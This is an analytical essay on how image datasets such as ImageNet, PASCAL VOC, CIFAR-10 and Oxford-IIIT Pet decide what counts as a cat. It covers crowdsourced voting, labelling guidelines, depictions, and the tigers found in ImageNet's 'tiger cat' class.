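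Most of these pictures were wrong. In a 2010 talk, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, Fei-Fei Li, one of the project's leaders, gave the share of search results that were correct for different mammals. The average was 26%, but cats did much better, with 59% for "domestic cat" and 74% for "Burmese cat". "Fisher cat", a name for a North American relative of the marten that isn't a cat, was near the bottom at 3%, presumably because the search returned many pictures of anglers and house cats.

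The narrower class may have done better because search engines at the time relied mainly on the words around a picture, such as its caption or file name. Someone who writes "Burmese cat" under a photograph probably has a particular animal in mind, whereas people use "cat" in the captions of cartoons, costumes and musicals. The percentages also fit another explanation, that the people who checked the pictures accepted other brown cats because they couldn't tell the difference.

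The search query also limited which label a photograph could get. A picture that turned up only in a search for "Burmese cat" could be labelled a Burmese cat or left out, but it could not be labelled a Siamese. A cat picture that its owner had posted under the title "Sunday on the sofa" might never have become a candidate for any cat class.

### A yes-or-no question

The team then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can take on small tasks, to check the candidates. Each worker saw a set of candidate pictures with the synset's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the pictures that contained the thing defined. The team encouraged workers to accept a picture even if the object was partly hidden, surrounded by clutter or one of several.

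The instruction on the basic version of the screen in Li's slides is "Click on the good images." Some workers clicked without reading or understanding the definition. This matters when a familiar word has an unfamiliar meaning, as in the WordNet entry where "keyboard" means a holder with hooks for keys. The team responded by adding a quiz on the definition. The same problem arises with cats. "Tiger cat" occurs twice in the tree of cat synsets on the 2009 poster, because WordNet uses the name for both a striped house cat and a South American wildcat. A search for "tiger cat" returns the same pictures in either case, so a worker who skips the definition can't know which animal to accept.

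Nobody asked the workers what a picture showed, so a worker who found an ocelot among the candidates for "Burmese cat" could reject it but could not record that it was an ocelot. An earlier project, the ESP game, had asked roughly that question. It showed one picture to two players, who each typed words for it and tried to match as many as possible before time ran out. Deng and colleagues point out that the players mostly typed basic-level words, the everyday names such as "bird" that Rosch had studied. Deng's team also wanted narrower classes, so they had to supply those names themselves.

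The drawback is that the question is leading. A person who would have called a picture "a brown cat" may well agree, if asked, that it contains a Burmese cat. A yes means that the worker accepts the name for the picture, but not necessarily that they would have chosen it. For "cat" this makes little difference, since most people would use that word anyway.

Speed was the reason for such a simple task. Li estimated the work for 40,000 synsets with 10,000 candidates each, if three people checked every picture at two pictures a second:

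$$\frac{40{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times 3}{2 \text{ per second}} = 600{,}000{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 19 \text{ years}$$

Li concluded on a slide that no graduate student would want to do this. The team instead hired more than 25,000 workers in 2008 and 2009, and by April 2010 ImageNet had 11 million images. Li's estimate allows half a second for each judgment, enough to notice a cat but hardly enough to compare its coat with a breed description.

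### How many votes make a cat?

Workers make mistakes and disagree, so the team collected several votes on each picture and accepted it only if a convincing majority said yes. Deng and colleagues show three pictures that six workers judged for "Burmese cat". All six said yes to one, four said yes to another, and they split three to three on the third.

They did not want to pay for the same number of votes in every class, because people agree about cats more readily than about Burmese cats. For each synset they therefore took a random sample of candidates and had at least ten people vote on each picture. From these votes they worked out how likely a picture was to be good after any given combination of yes and no votes. These are the figures for the two cat synsets:

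| Votes | Probability that the picture is good, "cat" | Probability that the picture is good, "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| One no | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| One yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| One yes, one no | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Two no | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Two yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Two yes, one no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Three yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |

For the remaining candidates, the team kept collecting votes until the figure reached a preset threshold. If the threshold were 0.95, a candidate for "cat" would get its label after two yes votes, which give a figure of 0.97. A candidate for "Burmese cat" would reach only 0.90 after three yes votes and would need at least one more person to vote. Deng and colleagues say that about five people might be necessary for a good consensus on a Burmese cat.

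Under this rule, a no vote can cancel out a yes vote. A cat picture with two yes votes and one no scores 0.85, the same as it did after one yes, so the two extra judgments the team paid for have not made it any more certain.

### Why the second yes adds less than it should

The table also contains evidence about how the workers made their mistakes. Suppose the votes were independent given the truth, which means that once we know whether a picture shows a cat, one worker's answer tells us nothing about how another will answer. Each yes would then multiply the odds that the picture is good by the same factor, however many votes came before it. (The odds are the probability that the picture is good divided by the probability that it isn't.) Going from one no to one vote of each kind adds a single yes, so for "cat" the factor is

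$$r = \frac{0.46/0.54}{0.07/0.93} \approx 11.3$$

After one yes, the odds for a cat picture are 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. A second yes should raise them to about 64, which is a probability of 0.985. A picture with one vote of each kind has odds of 0.46/0.54, and another yes should raise these to about 9.6, a probability of 0.91. For "Burmese cat", where workers were less reliable, the factor is only about 3.2. The published figures are all lower than these predictions:

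| Votes | "Cat", predicted | "Cat", published | "Burmese cat", predicted | "Burmese cat", published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two yes | 0.985 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Two yes, one no | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Three yes | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Even small gaps make a clear difference to the share of bad pictures that get through. Among Burmese cat candidates with three yes votes, independence predicts that about 4% are bad, while the published figure implies 10%. Rounding can't explain the gaps. Even with the least favourable rounding of the first three rows, the prediction for two yes votes on a cat stays above 0.98, and the published value cannot be more than 0.975. If the team's sample was small, chance may explain some of the difference, though it would be a coincidence for all six figures to fall on the same side of the predictions.

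More likely, workers share their mistakes, or some pictures are much harder than others. Imagine 100 pictures that don't show a Burmese cat. Eighty are obviously something else and get no yes votes. The other twenty show similar brown cats, and each worker accepts half of them. Each worker therefore wrongly accepts 10 of the 100 pictures. If mistakes fell at random, two workers would both accept only 1 of them, but here they both accept 5, because they make their mistakes on the same twenty pictures. Adding votes corrects careless clicks much better than it corrects a confusion most workers share.

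It is also unclear what makes a picture "good". Deng and colleagues mention no breeder or zoologist who decided, and the only evidence they describe is the votes. A picture therefore appears to count as good if the larger group of ten or more people decided that it was. If so, 0.97 is the chance that a larger group would agree with the first two voters, rather than the chance that the animal is a cat. A photograph of a brown crossbreed that nearly everyone mistook for a Burmese would count as a good picture of a Burmese cat. This would be a further reason not to expect the votes to be independent, because they would help determine the answer the team judged them against.

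Li's figure of 74% for Burmese cats supports the suspicion that "good" did not have one fixed meaning. The share of candidates that were good before anyone voted must lie between the share among pictures that got a no and the share among pictures that got a yes, since every picture gets one or the other. For Burmese cats, the table puts this range at 23% to 69%. The 74% in Li's talk is outside it, so the two sources must have used different candidates or a different standard.

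Deng and colleagues had a separate group of people check pictures from 80 synsets in the finished dataset. This group found 99.7% of them correct on average. That is a good result, especially compared with the raw search results, but the checkers also judged by eye and could have shared the workers' confusions. The figure also covers only pictures that the workers accepted, so it doesn't measure how many pictures of cats they rejected.

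In *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*, a set of lecture slides on computer vision, Hays describes agreement between workers as a common check that is insufficient on its own. Hays considers it more important to mix in test pictures whose answers the organisers already know, and to keep the workers who get them right. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random. For a Burmese cat, though, the organisers would need a better source for the known answer than another look at the picture.

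### Two sets of written rules

A dictionary definition leaves a lot for the worker to decide. The organisers of PASCAL VOC, a yearly computer vision competition that began in 2005, gave their annotators written guidelines instead. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues report in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* that they collected 500,000 photographs from Flickr for the 2007 dataset, using search words they had produced by free association. The words for cats included "feline", "kitten", "tabby", "ginger" and "stray".

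After this point the search word did not affect the label. Annotators saw photographs at random and marked every object that belonged to any of the 20 classes. A photograph found by searching for "living room" could therefore be labelled "cat" if there was a cat on the sofa. The annotators considered 44,269 photographs and discarded those that contained none of the 20 classes or that they could not label completely and with confidence. The final dataset has 9,963 photographs.

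The search words still affected what kinds of cat photographs entered the dataset. Flickr listed recent pictures first and the organisers collected theirs in January, so the dataset contains unusually many Christmas trees. The organisers had considered not using search words, but random Flickr pictures turned out to be mostly of people at parties.

Hays's slides reproduce the guidelines for the 2011 competition. The whole entry for cats is "Domestic cats (not lions etc.)". The entry for dogs likewise excludes wolves, but the one for horses includes donkeys and mules, and the one for birds is "All birds". The organisers evidently did not apply one principle to every class. A biologist would find the cat class narrow and the horse class too broad, since donkeys and horses are different species.

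The rule "domestic cats" names a taxonomic group, but annotators could apply it only by judging an animal's appearance. They would easily exclude a lion, but would probably label a European wildcat "cat" if it were photographed in somebody's garden. Under the guidelines, annotators also skip any object they can't identify with confidence and mark photographs with excessive motion blur as bad. Dark pictures are acceptable as long as the object is recognisable. PASCAL VOC's "cat" is thus a perceptual category, made up of animals that annotators confidently judged by sight to be domestic cats.

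CIFAR-10's makers used a different kind of rule. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) reproduces the instruction sheet for the students who filtered the search results. The main test is whether the student would be "quite likely to say the category name" when asked for a single basic category that describes the main object. The sheet does not define a cat. This test is almost exactly the perceptual definition, and it also specifies the question viewers should answer.

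The sheet also partly accounts for the influence a suggested label can have on the person checking it. It tells students not to reject an object seen from an odd angle or partly hidden if they might have labelled it correctly "without priming". This standard is good but hard to follow, because a student who has spent the afternoon looking at the results of cat searches has to judge how they might have labelled the object if they had not been expecting a cat.

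The students were supposed to leave out any doubtful picture. According to the instruction sheet, wrongly including a picture is worse than wrongly excluding one. They also had to leave out a picture of two equally prominent cats, even though it clearly showed cats. Krizhevsky paid the students by the hour so that they had no reason to rush, and he and his colleagues checked every label themselves. These measures make the labels more trustworthy, but partly because the pictures that remain are easier to label.

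The instruction sheet has no rule about lions. CIFAR-10's "cat" class excludes them because people who see a lion call it a "lion". CIFAR-100 has separate classes for lions, tigers and leopards. Krizhevsky notes that the classes in the two datasets don't overlap, so CIFAR-100's pictures can serve as examples of what CIFAR-10's ten classes exclude.

PASCAL VOC and CIFAR-10 therefore agree about the lion but not about the leopard cat, which turns up among CIFAR-10's cats. It isn't domestic, so PASCAL VOC's rule excludes it, while a student working on CIFAR-10 could accept it because it looks like something one would call a cat. (Both projects also have rules about drawings, and PASCAL VOC has one about toys, but those concern whether the word "cat" covers a representation, not which animals it covers.)

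### Labels that come from a record

Some datasets take the label from a person who knew the animal. In *Asirra*, Elson, Douceur and colleagues describe a test that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2007 to help websites keep out automated programs. A visitor has to pick out the cats from 12 photographs of cats and dogs. The photographs came from Petfinder.com, a pet adoption website that gave the researchers access to three million of them.

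Someone at a shelter had already listed each animal as a cat or a dog, for reasons unrelated to computer vision. A shelter worker who has fed and handled an animal is much better placed to know its species than a stranger looking at a photograph. The shelter also has an interest in listing the species correctly, because a family that wants a cat will not come to see an animal listed as a dog. These labels fit the taxonomic definition better than those from any of the procedures above, at least for distinguishing cats from dogs.

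The designers took the idea from an earlier programmer's test, which, the Spokesman-Review reported, asked users to pick out the people who were "hot" from a set of photographs. The right answers to that test could only be other people's opinions, since there is no further fact about who is hot. Whether an animal is a cat or a dog is a matter of fact, so people's judgements of the photographs can be checked against it. Elson and colleagues found that people could pass their test 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. To do so, they must have agreed with the shelters' records about nearly every photograph, which is good evidence that the perceptual and taxonomic definitions seldom conflict over ordinary pets.

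Breeds are harder to label. *Cats and Dogs*, by Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues, presents the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset of 7,349 photographs of 37 breeds, 12 of them cat breeds. Many of the pictures came from Catster and Dogster, websites where owners post photographs of their pets and state the breed. Others came from Flickr groups devoted to a single breed and from Google's image search. The team downloaded 2,000 to 2,500 candidates for each breed and kept at most 200.

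Annotators rejected pictures that were poorly lit or off-centre, or that showed a pet wearing clothes. Wrong breed labels were the most common problem in all the sources, because owners are often mistaken about the breed of the pet they post. The annotators reviewed the labels, corrected them where they could, and dropped the picture where they couldn't, for example because the animal was a crossbreed.

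This makes the label only partly record-based, because the owner states the breed but an annotator who has never met the animal can overrule it. Parkhi and colleagues don't say what evidence the annotators used, but it must often have been the photograph. An annotator relying on the photograph would catch an owner who called a tabby a Bengal, but could also wrongly relabel a pedigree cat whose papers were correct but which looked unlike the rest of its breed.

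Dropping the crossbreeds also leaves a dataset in which every cat belongs to exactly one breed, although most house cats belong to none. The dataset excludes crosses between breeds but includes the Bengal, which breeders created by crossing house cats with another species, the leopard cat.

A label can also exist before the photograph does. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues describe a test set of 50,000 images, made by asking people to photograph things in their own homes. The instructions specified the kind of object, how to position it, where to put it and the camera angle. Because the object was specified in advance, nobody needed to work out afterwards what an image was supposed to show. This made it possible to include views that people rarely post online, such as chairs lying on their sides.

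ObjectNet has 313 classes of household objects and none of animals, which would be difficult to position as instructed. The same approach could work for cats if the instructions asked only for things that owners can control. An owner could photograph the cat from behind or in a dark room, and the label would be right even if no stranger could recognise the animal. Someone asked for a picture of a cat must still interpret the word, for example by deciding whether a hybrid counts, just as someone asked for a teapot must decide whether a coffee pot counts.

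The difference between judging by eye and using records is easiest to see with the two photographs that appearance can't settle, the dark blur that was in fact a cat and the dog that everyone takes for one. This is how each procedure would probably treat them:

| Procedure | Dark blur | Dog that looks like a cat | Definition it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rejected | "Cat", if a search for cats found it | Perceptual |
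| PASCAL VOC | Left out | "Cat" | Perceptual, limited to domestic cats |
| CIFAR-10 | Rejected | "Cat", if a search for cats found it | Perceptual |
| Asirra | "Cat" | "Dog" | Taxonomic |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | Rejected as poorly lit | "Dog", unless an annotator overruled the owner | Taxonomic, with corrections by eye |
| Photographs taken on request, as for ObjectNet | "Cat" | "Dog" | Taxonomic, if the photographer knows the animal |

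In ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a picture could be labelled "cat" only if a search for cats had found it, which may prevent some mistakes. The owner of a dog that looks like a cat would probably have posted its picture with the word "dog" nearby, so a search for cats would be unlikely to find it. Captions are unreliable, as the 26% average for mammals shows, but the person who wrote the caption may have known the animal. PASCAL VOC's annotators ignored the search words and labelled whatever they saw, so their labels were more complete but didn't draw on what the owner knew.

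## Does a drawing or a toy of a cat count as a cat?

A drawing or toy of a cat is not a cat if ancestry is the test. A plush cat has no parents, and on Kripke's view it would not be a cat even if it purred. If appearance is the test, the answer depends on what someone has asked. A parent with a picture book can ask "Where's the cat?" and expect the child to point at a drawing, but the parent wouldn't include that drawing if a visitor asked how many cats they have.

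A *depiction* is a drawing, toy, sculpture or other representation of a thing, as opposed to a photograph of the thing itself. If a photograph shows a dark blur or a dog that looks like a cat, a record of which animal was photographed would settle the label. The label for a depiction depends instead on a rule that somebody has to write about how to use the word "cat".

### Rules for depictions

ImageNet's makers gave annotators the instruction "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", as quoted in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020). This does not rule out photographs of toys. For *Bugs in the Data* (2022), Luccioni and Rolnick had 20 wildlife experts check the 13,450 validation images in ImageNet-1k's wild-animal classes, which exclude domestic breeds. The experts found that 1.4% of the images, and 2.0% of those in the mammal classes, showed a toy,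 drawing, sculpture or other representation. They answered "Is this the right animal?" and "Is this a real animal?" separately, so they could mark a plush lion as the right animal but not a real one.

PASCAL VOC's annotators labelled objects in pictures, posters and signs only if they were photorealistic, and skipped cartoons and symbols. A cat in a calendar photograph therefore counts as a cat. So would a photorealistic painting of a cat that never existed, because the rule depends only on appearance. CAM2, a project at Purdue University, copied most of its labelling guidelines from PASCAL VOC's, including this rule. CVAT, which makes annotation software, instead advises annotators to skip things on posters, screens and packaging unless the project needs them.

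Other projects keep the word "cat" and record separately that the object is a depiction. Open Images, Google's collection of about nine million pictures, has a flag for "a cartoon or drawing of the object, not a real physical instance", according to its documentation page, *Subset with Bounding Boxes (600 classes)*. A plush cat is a physical object, so an annotator has to work out that "not a real physical instance" means "not a real physical cat".

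*OpenLex3D* (Kassab, Morin and colleagues, 2025) goes further by giving depictions their own list of labels. It tests programs that build a labelled three-dimensional map of a room, which a household robot might use. Four annotators describe each object in their own words, putting its proper names under "synonyms" and anything it pictures under "depictions". The instructions give the example of cats, saying that a painting, figurine or toy of a cat, or even a book about cats, can have "cat" under "depictions". A plush cat would be a "soft toy" that depicts a "cat". If a word appears under both headings, the organisers keep it only under "depictions", so one annotator could apparently overrule three who gave "cat" as the toy's name. A program that answers "cat" gets credit for naming a depiction, which ranks below a synonym but above a wrong answer.

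ReImageNet, the 2026 relabelling of ImageNet-1k's validation images by Volkov and colleagues, uses the tag "rendition" for depictions, including one of a tabby cat. They added the tag partway through the work because annotators kept asking questions such as whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun. Every picture in the "triceratops" class is a rendition, since nobody can photograph a living one, so a strict rule against depictions would have emptied the class.

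| Project | Cartoon of a cat | Plush cat |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (2009) | Rejected | No clear rule |
| PASCAL VOC | Not labelled | Not covered by the rule on pictures |
| Open Images | "Cat", with a flag | "Cat", with a flag, if the annotator treats toys as depictions |
| OpenLex3D | "Cat", listed as a depiction | "Cat", listed as a depiction |
| ReImageNet | A cat class, tagged "rendition" | A cat class, tagged "rendition" |

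Projects also disagree about what a depiction is. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) sorts pictures mainly by texture. Pictures that keep their fine texture are "natural", those with flat or simplified texture are "renditions", and mixed cases are "ambiguous". A sharp photograph of a plush cat shows plenty of texture, so it might well be natural by this rule, while Volkov's annotators would tag it as a rendition.

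Labelling rules can also leave some cases open. *SAM 3* (2025) is a program that outlines everything in an image that matches a phrase. Its developers accepted that annotators could reasonably disagree, for example about whether "person" includes the person's backpack. They collected reviews from three annotators for part of the test data to help capture the different readings.

### Is a picture of a bird a bird?

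At Google, Parrish and colleagues studied what people do when they have no rule to follow. Their images came from the 2021 contest CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning), which had no "cat" label. Ten contestants searched Open Images for pictures they expected image classifiers to get wrong, and submitted 10,668 different image-label pairs using 23 labels such as "muffin", "nurse" and "Thanksgiving". "Bird" was the only animal label and accounted for 26% of the pairs. Because the contestants were looking for hard cases, the disagreement rates below are much higher than they would be for ordinary photographs.

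In the first task, 41 paid raters in the United States, India and Canada, none with special training, judged whether labels applied to images. Nineteen raters judged each image-label pair. In an earlier version of the study, Parrish and colleagues report that the answer buttons for "bird" were "Bird", "Not Bird" and "Unable to tell", and that raters took an average of 5.6 seconds per pair.

In the second task, 56 new raters in the United States and India judged 8,326 of the same pairs, with 14 raters per pair. The first raters had disagreed on these pairs with each other or with at least one classifier. The new raters saw a machine's yes-or-no answer about the label, said whether the machine was right, and chose a reason if it was wrong. The researchers then converted each response into a judgment about the label, so that, for example, "the machine was wrong to say no" became a yes.

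They counted a pair as clear if at least 66% of the raters gave the same yes-or-no answer. By this standard, 38.5% of all pairs were unclear, as were 52% of the "bird" pairs. Raters clearly rejected "bird" for only 43 of its 2,781 pairs. In the first task, "unsure" was the most common answer for 2,039 pairs. The study gives this as 21.5% of all pairs, although 2,039 out of 10,668 is 19.1%.

Parrish and colleagues trace the disagreement to three sources: the image and its label, the raters' backgrounds, and the way the task is set. Two rather different problems fall under the first. Raters could not tell whether some people in white coats were physicians, because the photograph didn't show what their jobs were. They also disagreed or were unsure about "bird" for a painting of a bird, a sports team's bird mascot and a whole roast chicken. Here the photograph left out nothing important. The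 raters could see exactly what each thing was and did not know whether the word was supposed to cover it. (By ancestry, the chicken is the only bird of the three.)

The evidence on raters' backgrounds includes two drawings, one of which apparently shows only a bird's skeleton. For the first, 67% of American raters said "bird", 60% of Canadians said it was not a bird, and every Indian rater was unsure. For the second, 92% of Americans said "bird", while 60% of Canadians and 86% of Indians were unsure. Culture may partly explain these differences, but 60% of the Canadians is only three people. The study had five Canadian raters and wanted five for each pair, so the same five people gave nearly all of the Canadian answers. The researchers recorded nothing about raters' backgrounds except their country.

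How the task was set made a larger difference. Between the two tasks, 35.8% of the pairs changed category. Only 15 pairs switched between a clear yes and a clear no, and more than half of the changes were from unclear to a clear yes. For example, one picture was apparently a printed illustration with a caption naming a red-breasted fly-catcher. In the first task, 6 of the 19 raters said it was a bird and 12 were unsure. In the second, the raters learned that a machine had answered no, and 13 of the 14 said that the machine was wrong.

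Parrish and colleagues attribute such changes to slight differences in wording or presentation. But the second group also had written guidelines, which listed "artistic depiction of the label" among the reasons a machine might be wrong. A rater who read that list could reasonably conclude that a machine should call a drawn bird a bird, so the second task came close to supplying the missing rule for drawings.

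The researchers also estimated that, after allowing for the habits of individual raters, the task on its own explained 7.9% of the remaining variation in answers, the label 5.7% and the country 1.0%. They conclude that there cannot be one "gold standard" for labels and recommend that dataset makers measure ambiguity and hire raters from the communities that a program will affect. This is sensible for "Thanksgiving" but seems too pessimistic for drawings, because a sentence in the instructions could settle many of these cases, even if people still disagreed about whether it was the right sentence.

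### How classifiers do on depictions

The raters in the bird study seldom attributed a machine's mistakes to "artistic depiction". In one breakdown of the errors, at least a quarter of them chose this reason for only 59 of the 4,671 pairs. They may have labelled some drawings "atypical depiction" instead, which at least a quarter chose for 1,768 pairs.

ReImageNet's tags allow a more direct comparison. Volkov and colleagues took the 31,448 images to which they had given exactly one label and compared ten models' accuracy on the full set with their accuracy on the 410 images tagged only as renditions. The models were multimodal language models (which accept images as well as text), vision-language models (which match images to text) and supervised models (which rely on labelled images). All ten were less accurate on renditions.

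| Kind of model | All single-label images | Renditions | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal language models (3) | 74.5–77.9% | 72.9–75.6% | 1.3–2.3 |
| Vision-language models (3) | 88.5–89.7% | 84.9–85.9% | 3.7–4.2 |
| Supervised models (4) | 88.8–91.5% | 79.0–87.3% | 4.2–9.8 |

The smallest falls could easily be chance. A fall of 1.3 to 2.3 points on 410 images is only about five to nine images. For a model that is right about 76% of the time, the standard error, which is the typical size of the random variation in its score, is

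$$\sqrt{\frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{410}} \approx 0.021$$

or about 2 points. The supervised model EfficientNetV2 had the largest fall, 9.8 points or about 40 images, which is far too many to put down to luck.

A small fall in accuracy also doesn't mean that a model is good at recognising depictions. GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model, lost 2.3 points and scored 75.6% on renditions. EVA-02, a supervised model, lost 4.2 points but scored 87.3%. On this evidence, EVA-02 would be better at naming toys and drawings of things on ImageNet's list.

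The comparison also did not use matching pairs, such as a photograph and a drawing of the same kind of cat. Some classes contain many renditions and others none, so part of the difference may come from how the classes themselves differ. The published figures don't include a separate result for cats.

Volkov and colleagues suggest that learning from language helps models cope with stylised pictures, or renditions. Another explanation is that these models have seen more of them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that at least 7.9% of a collection of 200 million web images are renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. When they trained the vision-language model CLIP only on natural images from the web, it did noticeably worse on renditions, even though it still learned from captions.

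An earlier test by Hendrycks and colleagues supports this explanation. They reversed ImageNet's rule against drawings by collecting 30,000 depictions of 200 of its classes, using search terms such as "origami", "tattoo" and "plush object". ResNet-50, a standard supervised model, misclassified 7.9% of ImageNet's own images of those classes and 63.9% of the depictions. Training first on about ten times as many ImageNet images hardly helped. Training on a billion Instagram images could help, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram contains depictions while ImageNet excludes them. ImageNet's rule thus affected what the models learned as well as which images they had to classify.

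The fall in accuracy therefore shows that the models agree with the annotators' labels less often on renditions than on other images. It could show that they are worse at recognising cats only if a toy cat is a cat. EfficientNetV2 gave an accepted answer for 324 of the 410 renditions. If the rule were that a depiction never belongs to the class it depicts, all 324 answers would become mistakes, with no change in the model or the pictures. Even under that rule, the low score wouldn't show that a model distinguishes toys from real cats, because a model that misses a plush cat may have labelled it a cushion.

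### When to count them

Image search is a good reason to count depictions. A person who types "cat" may be looking for a cartoon to put on a birthday card. Kassab and colleagues include the motifs on objects among their search queries, since someone may ask a robot for the cushion with the cat on it. A program that describes children's books to a blind reader also needs to call a drawn cat a cat. Vision research offers some support too. Hendrycks and colleagues cite evidence that people recognise scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs.

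Anyone counting animals needs the opposite rule. A survey of stray cats from street photographs should leave out posters and garden ornaments, and an ecologist who trains a program on ImageNet's mammals would want to remove the 2% of images that don't show real animals. A pet door that opens for cats should stay shut for a dog carrying a plush cat. PASCAL VOC's rule would be a poor choice for the door because it counts a life-size photograph of a cat as a "cat", so a photograph could open it.

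A dataset with a separate flag for depictions can serve both purposes, since the search engine can ignore the flag and the pet door's designer can use it to remove the toys. Somebody still has to decide which objects get the flag. A taxidermied cat is a cat whether cats are defined by ancestry or by appearance, and it is arguably not a depiction, but it doesn't belong in a count of strays.

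## What do ImageNet's cat classes contain?

ImageNet-1k's organisers picked its 1,000 synsets for a competition, and five of these are for domestic cats. The definitions below come from WordNet, as reproduced in HyperDic's *house_cat* entry.

| Class | WordNet definition | What the definition goes by |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby | "A cat with a grey or tawny coat mottled with black" | Coat |
| Tiger cat | "A cat having a striped coat" | Coat |
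| Persian cat | "A long-haired breed of cat" | Breed |
| Siamese cat | A slender, short-haired, blue-eyed breed with a pale coat and dark ears, paws, face and tail tip | Breed |
| Egyptian cat | "A domestic cat of Egypt" | Place |

WordNet lists 16 kinds of domestic cat, including tomcats, alley cats and mousers. A striped male that lives on the street and catches mice belongs to at least four of them. This overlap is a problem for a classifier, which has to return one class per image, but not for a dictionary, which only has to record what each word means.

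ImageNet-1k has no plain "cat" class, and it leaves out most of the 16 kinds, including the Burmese cat. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) points out that it has no class for a black cat either. An ordinary short-haired black cat is neither striped nor mottled, and it isn't a Persian or a Siamese. Unless it comes from Egypt, none of the thousand classes is correct for it, so even a program that recognises the animal has to give a wrong answer.

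Eight more classes cover wild cats: lion, tiger, leopard, snow leopard, jaguar, cheetah, cougar and lynx. Most of these are better defined, because the class name includes a scientific name. For example, sample results that the University of Tokyo posted from the 2010 competition include "leopard, Panthera pardus" and "tiger, Panthera tigris". There is no class for any of the small striped or spotted wildcats, such as the oncilla and the ocelot. The class "Madagascar cat" is for the ring-tailed lemur, which isn't a cat.

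### How tigers became tiger cats

Kisel and colleagues show four images from the "tiger cat" class: a striped house cat, a grey cat whose coat is hard to see, a South American wildcat, and a tiger. Each image probably got its label in a different way.

The "tiger cat" class was meant for striped house cats, but these also fit "tabby". In common usage, a tabby is any house cat with a striped, spotted or swirled coat and an M-shaped mark on its forehead. Most dictionaries treat tiger cats as a type of tabby, and some count stripes as a kind of mottling, so WordNet's wording doesn't separate the two classes either. To prevent overlap, ImageNet's organisers required that no class be an ancestor of another in the WordNet hierarchy, a rule Luccioni and Rolnick quote. WordNet puts "tabby" and "tiger cat" side by side under "domestic cat", so they satisfy this rule even though both can describe the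 same animal.

The image of the grey cat was added to the "tiger cat" class when the workers voted. They could only accept or reject that name, so a worker who saw a house cat with a faint pattern had little reason to reject it.

The wildcat's label goes back to the search for candidate pictures, because "tiger cat" has two meanings in WordNet. One is a striped house cat, and the other is *Felis tigrina*, a medium-sized wildcat of Central and South America with a dark-striped coat. Each class in the dataset has its own WordNet number, and *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) gives the number for "tiger cat" as n02123159, which is the house cat. Kisel and colleagues think the animal in their picture could be an oncilla, an ocelot or a margay, and that all three fit the wildcat definition. They also say that people use "tiger cat" more often for these wildcats than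 for striped house cats, but they give no figures.

The search probably brought in the tigers too, since "tiger" is one of the search words. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) attributes several similar mistakes to this kind of ambiguity. One was the reverse, with house cats of the Blue Lynx Ragdoll variety appearing in the lynx class.

However, a search only supplies candidate images, and several workers must have accepted each tiger. Kisel and colleagues take this as a warning about the expertise and motivation of cheap annotators. A lack of expertise is unlikely to be the problem, because almost anyone can tell a tiger from a tabby. Workers may have clicked without looking carefully, and *ConceptExplainer* (2022) notes that the tigers in this class tend to be small in the picture.

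The workers may also have followed the definition. They saw "a cat having a striped coat", and a tiger fits that description if "cat" includes big cats, as it does in one of WordNet's senses. The entry excludes tigers because it sits under "domestic cat", but the definition doesn't mention this. A conscientious worker could therefore have accepted a tiger, and more votes from other conscientious workers would not have removed it.

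Kisel and colleagues found that tigers make up a significant part of the class in both the training and validation sets. The organisers collected the validation images up to three years after the training images, using much the same procedure. Careless clicks alone would be unlikely to put so many tigers into the same wrong class both times.

### Estimating the number of tigers

Several groups have found these tigers while studying something else. *ConceptExplainer* describes 11 images labelled "tiger cat" that an older classifier, GoogLeNet, classified as tigers, and all 11 appear to be tigers. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) reports that a classifier's internal responses to 50 "tiger cat" images formed two clusters, one consisting of tigers.

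To estimate how common they are, Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a vision-language model, on the training images. The model assigns each image the class whose name best matches it, and the table shows how often it assigned each class.

| Original label | Predicted "tiger" | Predicted "tabby" | Predicted "tiger cat" | Predicted another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger cat | 23.8% | 57.2% | 6.9% | 12.1% |
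| Tabby | 0% | 76.4% | 8.5% | 15.1% |
| Tiger | 99.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.7% |

Kisel and colleagues trust the 23.8% as an estimate of the share of tigers in the "tiger cat" class, while noting that any mismatch in the table could be either a wrong label or a wrong prediction. The other rows help to check this. Suppose a share *p* of the class really are tigers, the model recognises a share *a* of tigers, and it mistakes a share *b* of the other animals for tigers. Then

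$$0.238 = a\,p + b\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{0.238 - b}{a - b}$$

The "tiger" row suggests that *a* is about 0.992, and the "tabby" row suggests that *b* is about 0. These values make *p* about 0.24. If the class has about 1,300 training images, as is typical, roughly 300 of them would be tigers.

These values for *a* and *b* come from other classes and may not apply to this one. If the misplaced tigers are small in the picture and the model recognises only 80% of them, the true share is about 30%. If it labels 5% of the other animals as tigers, perhaps because some are striped wildcats, the true share is about 20%. Either way, tigers are a substantial part of the class. A person would have to look through the images to get an exact count.

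The 6.9% is much harder to interpret because OpenCLIP had to choose between two names that fit the same animal and usually preferred "tabby". It even chose "tiger cat" slightly more often for images labelled "tabby" than for those labelled "tiger cat". The share of images that show striped house cats may therefore be higher than 6.9%.

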